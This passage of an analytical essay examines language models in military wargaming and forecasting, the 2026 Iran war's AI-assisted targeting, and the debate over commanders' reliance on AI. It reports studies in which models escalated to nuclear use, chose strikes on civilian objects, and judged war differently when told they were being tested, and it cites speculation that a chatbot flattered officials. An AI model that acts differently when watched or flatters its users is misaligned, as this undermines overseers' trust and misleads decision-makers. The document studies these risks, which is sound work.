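| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The deadline mainly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. Its average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198. Claude lost more games with a deadline largely because it had learned to dismiss GPT-5.2 as a threat, and GPT-5.2 then escalated.

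Few games were played, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3 per cent of the time. The same calculation for Claude's eight wins also gives 3 per cent, although the two results are not independent because the models played each other.

A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one deadline scenario, the prompt told players that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, losing meant the destruction of the regime. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in world power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He does mention that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in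 early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the program did not enforce the deadline, which suggests that time pressure played some part. Running the same story many times with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

Planners risk changing how the simulated enemy behaves when they include a deadline in their question. GPT-5.2 might play a reckless government when asked "How will they respond to a six-week campaign?" and a passive one when asked "How will they respond to continued strikes?", which sets no deadline. Real governments react to deadlines too, so some change could be correct, but these games don't show how large it should be.

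### Asking again and asking differently

A planner who asks a model the same question twice may get two different answers. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models write free-form advice to the president in a simulated Taiwan crisis. They collected 20 answers at a time and measured how much each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. When they tested the measure, replacing words with synonyms produced a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as real differences in content, and all five models gave answers that differed by that standard.

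Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, and setting it to zero removes most of this variation between runs. But rewording the prompt without changing its meaning still changed the advice, and for most of the models it could change it more than randomness had. Two officers who phrase the same question differently could therefore expect different responses from the enemy. However, the score measures only how much two texts differ, and two different recommendations can both be sound.

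Fixed options make it easier to see when answers conflict. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reported about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times.

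Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Requiring all five runs to agree is a strict test, so the 43 per cent figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. A model that gives its most common answer 80 per cent of the time will give it in all five runs only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). At least four of the five runs agreed on 67 per cent of the prompts.

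Inconsistency matters more in a prediction than in advice, because several recommendations may be defensible but the neighbour's leaders will do only one thing. If a model gives its most common answer in 80 per cent of runs, a single run will be right only 80 per cent of the time, even if that answer is always correct. But a consistent model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

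Asking a model a question only once would hide the uncertainty in its answer. A staff could instead ask the same question many times and treat the share of runs that give an answer as the probability of that answer. If eight runs in ten predicted that the neighbour would hold out, the staff would put the chance at 80 per cent. That is reasonable only if predictions made in 80 per cent of runs come true about 80 per cent of the time, which the staff could learn only from a record of past questions and results.

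### The country counts for more than the leader

In the same scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

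The models in Lamparth's game behaved much the same whether the players were described as pacifists or sociopaths. Payne similarly reports that each model kept its own style whether it played a cautious, intellectual president or an unpredictable, risk-taking premier. These studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the pattern fits the survey research in which simulated respondents fell back on assumptions about their country. A planner who names the enemy state in a prompt may get a plausible account of how that state usually behaves but little about its current leaders.

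GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the nuclear benchmark. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games, but in the benchmark it, like every other model tested, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on each turn would make at least one in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation, may explain much of the rest. Neither figure therefore measures the model's general readiness to use nuclear weapons, still less an enemy's.

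### A dial for the enemy's aggression

Simple instructions can make a model escalate much less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with a small Mistral model, changing either the temperature or a few lines of the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Asking the model to weigh its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
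| Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result supports that view for a model that advises one's own side, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals under that prompt.

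The same result is a warning about using a model to play the enemy. A sentence in the prompt cut the simulated countries' aggression by more than half, though it added no evidence about how real governments behave. An officer who adds a similar sentence to a planning tool, perhaps to keep its advice responsible, may also make the enemy in its wargames less dangerous. The staff also has no obvious way to choose the right temperature setting for the model, because a real enemy has no equivalent setting to match.

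Models also differ in how much civilian harm their choices cause. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses 90 simulated conflicts in three regions to test three models for legal risk and regional bias. All three broke the legal rule against attacking civilian objects, at rates of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the conflicts went on. If the island staff switched from Gemini to Llama, it might therefore start to expect attacks on its own ports and power stations.

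Chupilkin found that models judge war differently when told in a prompt that they are being tested (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 2026). Even careful testing may therefore not show how a model will behave in use.

### Playing, advising and predicting

Developers soon replace the models that researchers test, which is a good reason to ignore the exact figures from 2024. Payne expected his own models to be out of date shortly. But the models in the August 2026 benchmark still often contradicted themselves, two years after the first such results. Replacement also means that a military staff that spends a year learning that its model underestimates a neighbouring state cannot assume the next version will make the same mistake.

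A second objection is that playing a leader, advising one and predicting one are different tasks. Payne's results suggest that the distinction matters. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 points, while Claude's averaged 187 and Gemini's 183. Using GPT-5.2's own play to predict the other two would have given estimates more than 100 points too low on average, whereas its forecasts were too low by only 43 points. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts include those it made when it played itself. Still, a planner should probably ask a model what the enemy will do rather than have it play the enemy and treat its move as a prediction.

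These experiments only partly support the third premise. They show that a model's guess about an enemy can change when the enemy has not, which is a good reason to trust it less than a confirmed count of missile launchers. They do not show that a human analyst would guess better, because none compared model and human forecasts of human decisions. The choices made by Lamparth's 48 expert teams make such a test possible. Researchers could give current models the briefing for the Taiwan game, ask them to forecast what the teams chose, and put the same question to experts who had not played.

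## The 2026 Iran war as a test of the claim

The fourth premise is that errors about people make strategies fail and that nobody catches these errors in time. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the hardest recent test of that premise and of the argument as a whole. American forces used AI-generated analysis on a very large scale, several confident forecasts about Iranians proved wrong, and the war is now in its tenth month. These facts fit the claim, but they would fit equally well if people had made the bad forecasts and software had only found the targets. Testing the claim therefore requires establishing whether people or software made each forecast.

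Former officials told O'Connor for his *Newsweek* article that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The headline, which says that AI "betrayed" the war, puts more of the blame on the software than they did.

### From the first strikes to the fight over Hormuz

In the first 24 hours, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a month the total was 13,000, according to O'Connor, which means the pace fell to an average of roughly 400 a day after the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

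A ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks failed a few days later and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports, but on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By then, a campaign against Iran's missiles and the remains of its nuclear programme had become an open-ended fight over the strait, Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) reported. Ten nights of American bombing in July did not break Iran's hold on the strait, according to Axios' *Iran mediators push new ceasefire as Trump eyes all-out war* (2026).

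O'Connor writes that Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Washington in July that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), Cooper was discussing only the previous two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz. He said that American forces had still not struck 20 per cent of the targets designated for Operation Epic Fury, the campaign that opened the war. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) interprets the report the same way. The United States had therefore run short of targets for one limited campaign, not of targets in Iran. Cooper saw no point in continuing that campaign unless the president returned to major combat, and Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

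The pause did not lead to a settlement. Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported that there was still no way out in sight in late August, although Trump had repeatedly said the war was won or a deal nearly complete. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and more tankers came under attack (CBS News' *Live Updates*). American forces say they have redirected at least 163 vessels under the blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf.

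Whether this amounts to failure depends partly on the aim. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Eyal (2026), in *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran*, harshly criticizes Israel's plan to topple the government but considers the deep damage to Iran's military and nuclear industries beyond dispute. Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and that he needs neither a deal nor more bombing. The plan failed most clearly where it depended on what Iranians would do.

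### Expectations and events

On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the case for war to Trump in the White House. The Times of Israel's *Top Trump aides told him PM's prewar regime change forecast was 'farcical'* summarises a *New York Times* investigation of that meeting and the decisions that followed. The table compares the reported expectations with what happened.

| Expectation | Mainly about | What happened |
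|---|---|---|
| Strikes could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks | What Iran had | Iran was still launching missiles daily nearly six weeks later |
| Iran would be too weak to block the strait | What Iran had | Iran blocked it immediately |
| Iran would probably be unable to hit American assets in nearby countries | What Iran had | Iran launched thousands of missile and drone attacks on nearly all its neighbours |
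| Protests would resume and the opposition could take power | What Iranians would do | No major protests followed, and the government survived |
| Iran would give in before it closed the strait (Trump's own view) | What Iranians would do | Iran closed the strait and has not given in |

Three of the five expectations concerned Iran's weapons and what it could do with them. An error of that kind is a miscount or a misjudgement of equipment, and under the third premise AI is better at such questions. However, Small Wars Journal describes two of the same expectations as Iranian restraint over the strait and non-aggression towards the Gulf states. If that is right, planners thought Iran would choose not to act, which would be a misreading. The documents that could show which version planners believed are still secret.

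Small Wars Journal attributes the expectation of a mild response partly to Iran's recent behavior. Iran had reacted with relative restraint when the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and had done little to rescue its allies Hamas and Hezbollah. The *New York Times* account also says that Iran's tepid response in June 2025 reinforced Trump's impression that the war would be very quick.

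A statistical model could have made the same mistake. One simple rule for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so three cases of restraint out of three give an 80 per cent chance of restraint next time ((3 + 1) / (3 + 2)). But none of those episodes began with an attempt to destroy the Iranian government. A government that expects to fall anyway has much less reason to hold back, and neither the rule nor the memory of past restraint accounts for that.

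### Who forecast an uprising

The forecast of an uprising came from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, but accounts differ on how quickly the agency expected results. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel's Mossad promised it could ignite regime change in Iran, says report*, which also draws on the *New York Times*, Mossad chief David Barnea told Netanyahu days before the war that the agency could rouse the Iranian opposition and bring about regime change. He had presented the idea to senior American officials in mid-January. The Jerusalem Post, quoting the same investigation, gives the forecast as unrest that would probably start within days of the first strikes and "could even lead to the collapse of Iran's government".

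The Jerusalem Post's own sources say that Barnea gave the Israeli cabinet several scenarios and called one year the most likely time for regime change. Eyal reports that the Mossad told ministers in a presentation that it would take "one to three years". These versions are compatible if Barnea expected riots within days and the fall of the government much later. The riots did not come, so that forecast failed. It is too early to judge the longer forecast, which put the government's fall between February 2027 and February 2029.

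Ministers seem to have remembered the promise but not the timetable. One told Eyal that they had understood the plan to be "rapid and sweeping regime change". A qualification on an agency's slide can evidently fail to reach the audience even when no software removes it.

All of these sources have interests to protect. The Jerusalem Post suggests that the leaks against Barnea came from people shifting blame, but its account in his favour also relies on anonymous sources. The Intercept's *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* reports that the Mossad's new director dismissed the heads of its intelligence directorate and its Iran division in August. It also quotes an admission by the agency's former chief of influence operations that "no one actually knows how to overthrow a regime" or what the chances of success are.

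The plan needed many people to act as predicted. About 15,000 Kurdish fighters would invade from the west under Israeli air cover and gather recruits until 150,000 to 200,000 people were advancing on Tehran, so each original fighter had to attract between nine and 12 others. Meanwhile, other minorities would rise up and crowds would fill the streets. A plan can be unlikely to succeed even if each step seems likely. If this one needed American approval, Turkish tolerance, Kurdish unity and a popular uprising, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance, all four would happen only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴).

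Trump stopped the Kurdish invasion about a week into the war, reportedly after Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called him. The Mossad can therefore say that its plan was never properly tested, and The Jerusalem Post reports a similar argument, that the invasion was meant to trigger the rest of the plan. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Why Did the Plan to Bring Iran's Kurds into the War Collapse* blames serious misjudgements of the Kurdish groups, Iran's political system and popular support for regime change. The Mossad's defence is reasonable for the invasion but weaker for the protests. One Israeli minister told Eyal that even before the Kurdish plan collapsed, the agency had failed to deliver much of what it promised.

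### The people who warned against it

According to Eyal, the research division of Israeli military intelligence wrote before the war that the Iranian government was unlikely to collapse. It doubted that the Kurds were reliable, called American support unclear, and expected the government to shut down the internet at once, which would make a revolt hard to coordinate. It also warned that a failed attempt would increase the danger of Iran rushing to build a nuclear weapon.

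American officials had similar doubts. According to Middle East Eye, military leaders advised Trump not to expect protests during a bombing campaign. In the weeks before the war, the CIA assessed that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards could replace Khamenei, though RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* notes that the agency apparently offered this as one possibility among several. CIA director John Ratcliffe called the forecast of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio agreed in cruder terms. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Israelis were overselling their plan. He also warned that securing the strait would be extremely difficult and that a major campaign would drain American stocks of missile interceptors.

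Officials have reason to remember doubting a war that went badly, so their recollections call for some caution. The Israeli written assessment is better evidence because it predates the outcome. Eyal says Netanyahu undoubtedly received it. Several ministers insist they heard no objections from the army, but military officials say they presented the risks orally and in writing.

The second half of the fourth premise, that nobody catches the error in time, is false for this war. Several people caught it, and the leaders went ahead anyway. Just Security considers it more significant that Trump's senior advisers rejected the core of Netanyahu's case than that Netanyahu made it. The warnings may have had little effect partly because they mostly concerned an uprising, which the *New York Times* account says mattered less to Trump than killing Khamenei and damaging Iran's forces. Only Caine's warning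 about the strait bore directly on Trump's own aims, and Trump dismissed it because he thought Iran would capitulate first. The reporting attributes this belief about Iran's resolve to Trump himself.

### Three explanations

AI could have contributed to the outcome in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence needed | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis misread Iran | A machine's forecast of Iranian behaviour and a decision that relied on it | None |
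| People misread Iran, and AI made the strikes faster | Bad forecasts by identifiable people, and AI in the targeting process | Strong for both |
| AI led leaders to take the number of targets struck for progress | Leaders who inferred success from such counts, and did so more because of AI | Some for the inference, only expert opinion for AI's part in it |

No public record shows that decision-makers relied on an AI forecast of how Iranians would behave. The claim that AI analysis misread Iran does circulate. A passage reposted in Elektrine's *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* states that AI simulations projected a rapid collapse of the government and that logistics models forecast control of the strait within 12 hours, but it gives no source for either statement. The closest public evidence is a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude to simulate battle scenarios,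 but the report does not say that any scenario concerned Iranian politics.

Descriptions of Israel's systems suggest the same. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* describes software that uses records of about 60,000 earlier flight paths to predict where a missile will land, and other tools that combine intelligence into a "target factory". The missile software sometimes processes data before a launch, so it may anticipate one kind of enemy action, but that is very different from forecasting whether a population will revolt.

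Marcus suggests that a language model might have done harm unnoticed by flattering its users, as these models tend to do. He finds it easy to imagine senior officials being taken in. An official who already expected a short war could have become more certain after asking a chatbot about it. This is plausible, but Marcus presents it as speculation.

Secrecy could hide such a case, but the absence of a report is still some evidence against one, because so much else has leaked. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent chance that a machine forecast mattered, and a 60 per cent chance that this would have come out by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate to about 29 per cent. Ministers, the Mossad and the Israeli army have all been blaming one another, and a faulty program would have been convenient to blame. The inference is weaker for an unlabelled machine judgement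 inside a human report, like the one about the Chinese ship, since the people leaking might not know it was there. Logs of what officers and analysts asked their language models before 28 February would be far better evidence.

The best-supported explanation is that people misread Iran and AI made the strikes faster. The reporting attributes the forecasts to Barnea, Netanyahu and Trump, and American officials credit AI with speeding up targeting. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also concludes that AI can shorten the process of finding and striking a target. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London think tank, said the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly (RUSI, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026).

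It is less clear that speed made the misreading worse. A fast campaign can use up its targets before anyone learns that an assumption was wrong. But if the pace after the first day was even, the attackers had struck only about 3,400 of the month's 13,000 targets when Trump stopped the Kurdish invasion, so the leaders had time to reconsider. They kept bombing even though a central part of the plan was gone, which suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle.

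**AI led leaders to mistake the number of targets struck for progress.** Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. He argues that the systems generate as many valuable targets as possible without assessing whether more strikes lead to strategic success. Trump's early claims of victory fit this description, but they do not show that target counts persuaded him, or that he would have been more cautious with a shorter list of targets.

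Cooper's statements provide evidence both for and against the claim. In his first interview of the war, he inferred that Iran was desperate from the drop in the size of its launches, from dozens of drones and missiles together to one or two at a time (JNS). A country saving its missiles for a long war would produce the same figures, and in April Iran still had enough missiles and launchers to continue for an extended period, according to the assessment that The Times of Israel reports. In July, however, Cooper advised stopping the bombing around the strait because he thought it had reached the limit of its effectiveness, even though he credited it with significantly reducing Iran's ability to attack ships.

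Commanders drew such conclusions from counts long before AI. O'Connor compares the July episode with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. AI could make the habit worse by producing larger numbers sooner. To show that it did, researchers would need the briefings that leaders received and evidence that the strike totals changed their decisions. They could also check whether the briefings included figures on Iranian politics or shipping alongside the number of targets.

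### The school in Minab

Avoiding the war's best-known targeting disaster required knowing that a building was a school, not predicting what Iranians would do. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare also cites a *New York Times* report that an investigation, then still under way, had found the United States responsible.

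Press reports attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Only the last is specific to AI, since old data and ignored warnings can mislead a staff with or without software. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings, so the public did not know whether software had nominated the school as a target, which records it had used, or what the officer who approved the strike had seen.

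The pace of strikes matters even if AI is no less accurate than people. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a civilian building that the records describe wrongly. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit such a building about every ten days, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit one about every day. If both have the same list of 13,000 targets, each will hit 13 such buildings unless it learns from its early mistakes. The slower force has more time to find the faulty records and correct the rest of the list.

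Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, rather than from whether a person or a machine decides. A strike on a school may also change what a population will endure, as the funerals did in the island example. No published evidence shows whether the Minab strike had that effect in Iran.

### How much the misreading explains

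The first half of the fourth premise, that errors about people make strategies fail, holds only in part for this war. The clearest harm from such an error came after Trump halted the Kurdish invasion. Eyal reports that the Mossad improvised a replacement within 48 hours, and the Israeli Air Force began targeting the checkpoints of the Basij, a militia that helps the government suppress protest. Netanyahu called on Iranians to take to the streets at Nowruz, the Persian new year, but they stayed at home. One decision-maker told Eyal that this effort diverted aircraft from strikes on the nuclear programme. Because of a false belief about the population, Israel used flights and munitions that it could have used elsewhere.

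Poor planning made the damage worse. Erdoğan's opposition was foreseeable, yet Eyal found no sign that Israel had prepared for it, and he writes that the campaign as a whole never went through a comprehensive staff review. Under NATO's rules, planners would have recorded Turkish and American consent as assumptions and prepared a fallback plan in case either was withheld. The published accounts attribute this gap to political pressure and secrecy rather than to planners dropping their fallback plans because they trusted AI. Netanyahu pressed for an earlier date, and ministers barely discussed the full plan because they feared leaks.

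The struggle over the strait has more mixed causes. Trump misjudged Iran's resolve, but the United States also had too few interceptors, as Caine had predicted. In July he warned that the shortage could limit the protection of American forces and allies. A correct forecast of Iran's response would not in itself have supplied more interceptors, but it might have led the United States to build up its stocks and arrange escorts for tankers before the war, or to settle for a smaller aim. Two days before the first strikes, Rubio told Trump that the United States should not fight for an uprising but could destroy Iran's missile programme. Even that narrower plan needed a forecast of what Iran would do to shipping during the bombing.

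## The dispute over how far commanders should rely on AI

Both sides of the argument about AI in command can cite the war with Iran. American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in less than a week. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Supporters conclude that AI gives commanders a decisive advantage in speed. Critics reply that speed did not correct a mistaken idea of the enemy. The two sides disagree about which tasks to give the software and how much time people should have to check the results, but few people on either side want to ban it or let it decide alone.

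### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In its strategy, the department describes military AI as a race that the fastest learner will win, and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what its operators intend.

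The strategy sets out procedures based on this view. Suppliers should be able to deliver new models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law, and officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. The Agent Network project is meant to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This would bear directly on the risk of misreading an adversary, because it involves pressing an opponent and interpreting the reaction. The strategy does not explain how analysts would distinguish a reaction to American pressure from something the opponent already planned to do.

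Speed matters most when targets move. In the invented case of the disputed island, suppose that half of the neighbour's missile launchers change position each day. If the staff takes three days to plan a strike, only 12.5 per cent of the launchers will still be where the planners found them, compared with about 71 per cent if it takes 12 hours. The slower staff would bomb mostly empty ground, and the launchers it missed could shoot down its pilots, so taking time for careful analysis can lead to deaths.

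But planning a strike in 12 hours does not help anyone predict more accurately what the neighbour's leaders will do. Trump and Netanyahu had both received warnings about the plan before the Iran war, and faster analysis would not have made them listen.

The strategy may also reward over-reliance. It directs the Pentagon's AI office to measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and makes these figures the main basis for future funding. An officer who accepts every suggestion unread adds as much to the usage figures as one who checks each suggestion. Measuring mission impact could correct this for targeting, but it would work less well for forecasts about an enemy government, because a forecast's value may not become clear for months.

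Military leaders answer such worries by saying that people remain in charge. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Cooper as writing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Other commanders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search data much faster than people can.

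Leaving the final decision to a human does not guarantee independent judgement, however. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning made the final decision themselves. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". For example, an officer choosing among three targets on a screen cannot choose a fourth that the software left out.

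### The case for wider use

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that armed forces should use AI for much more than targeting, for example to resupply ammunition. Artillery units that find targets faster with Maven will also run out of shells faster unless resupply speeds up too. Software could track each unit's stock, estimate what it will fire next, and draft a delivery plan in minutes, which would give planners time to revise the plan if a road closed or the battle moved.

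Their second example, the planning of daily air missions, shows why the existing process is a poor standard of safety. Different headquarters hold different copies of the target list, so a planner with an old copy may send an aircraft to bomb a building that has since been added to the no-strike list. The target list closes 36 hours before the flights, and adding a target after that is hard because each aircraft that planners reassign leaves a gap elsewhere. The shared database and scheduling software that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose would ease both problems.

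Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco study air missions, which involve things a planner can count, such as ammunition and aircraft. They leave out strategic planning, and they want to limit language models to narrow jobs such as preparing versions of documents for allies. Their case for wider use of AI therefore does not support asking a model when a government will concede.

It could still reduce misreading indirectly, by freeing officers to think about the enemy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect assigning aircraft to missions to take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18. If the island staff saves ten hours this way, its commander can start the strikes ten hours sooner or have the staff spend that time asking whether the strikes will influence the neighbour's leaders at all. The "AI-first" strategy, which requires monthly reports on cycle times for its leading projects,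 encourages the earlier start. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may underestimate the time and people that a difficult judgement needs.

### Judgement as a skill that needs practice

Some critics would object even if the software made no mistakes. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. The paper argues that officers acquire this ability by making decisions under uncertainty, and that they lose the practice when software decides for them.

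Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, use Aristotle to reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. For Aristotle, practical wisdom is the ability to work out what is right in a particular situation, and people develop it through practice. On this view, an officer who keeps deferring to a machine is forming a habit of deference, even if the machine's advice is better than his own. But Ringquist and Thompson add that an officer who routinely ignores tools that could improve his decisions may lack prudence.

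If they are right, a commander needs to know more than a system's accuracy before adopting it. Using it might improve a staff's decisions this year but mean that, ten years later, no one on the staff can tell when it is wrong. Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, similarly see the Pentagon's push for AI as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority, a larger change than new equipment.

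The argument that skill declines rests on limited evidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. The students in the cockpit experiment followed wrong advice 65 per cent of the time, but it misled the West Point cadets only about 8 per cent of the time, so the rate depends on the people and the task. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to show whether their skills declined.

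*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer test, in medicine. The study covered experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, they found a growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

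Doctors perform hundreds of such examinations and usually learn the results, but a general may try to coerce a foreign government only once in his career, and historians may still dispute the outcome after he retires. Officers have few chances to become good at such judgements, and the experts in Tetlock's study, who had studied politics for years, barely did better than chance. The fear of lost skill is therefore more convincing for routine tasks, such as recognising a launcher in a photograph, than for forecasts of an enemy's resolve. Ringquist and Thompson argue that commanders will sometimes have to plan without access to AI, which applies to both kinds of task.

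### Why cheaper prediction might make people more important

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay are more hopeful in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means filling in missing information. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Military predictions are useless without data and someone to judge what the results are worth, so cheaper prediction should increase demand for both.

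The island example shows how judgement differs from prediction. Suppose the attacker would lose 20 units in lives, money and goodwill by launching air strikes, and a reliable forecaster gives the strikes a 30 per cent chance of producing a withdrawal. A government that values the withdrawal at 100 units expects a gain of 30 and has a reason to strike, but one that values it at 50 units expects a gain of 15 and does not. Both accept the forecast, and they might disagree just as much if it were more accurate.

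Goldfarb and Lindsay use data quality and the difficulty of the judgement to decide which tasks suit machines. The table gives examples of how their scheme applies to the island.

| | People can state in advance what they want | People have to decide as events unfold |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate: scheduling fuel deliveries to an airbase | Let the machine predict and people decide: choosing which launchers to strike near a town |
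| **Poor data** | Automation is premature: firing at any unidentified aircraft | Leave it to people: deciding whether bombing will make the neighbour withdraw |

The "six weeks" forecast belongs in the bottom right of the table, although a probability of 80 per cent makes it look as if it should be higher. In war, problems tend to move down the table because an enemy has good reason to corrupt the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become targets themselves.

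Their article predates the spread of language models, which make prediction harder to separate from judgment. A model's recommended course of action implies a trade-off between civilian deaths and destroyed launchers, even if no one specified one. A staff that follows the recommendation can therefore adopt the model's values without noticing. Those values can differ between models. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini.

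An army also won't necessarily fund human judgement just because it has become more valuable. Unit 8200 reportedly cut its Arabic specialists as it expanded its data mining. By Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning, it should have kept them, because more translated calls meant more work for people who knew that "watermelon" could mean a bomb.

### One way of thinking in every headquarters

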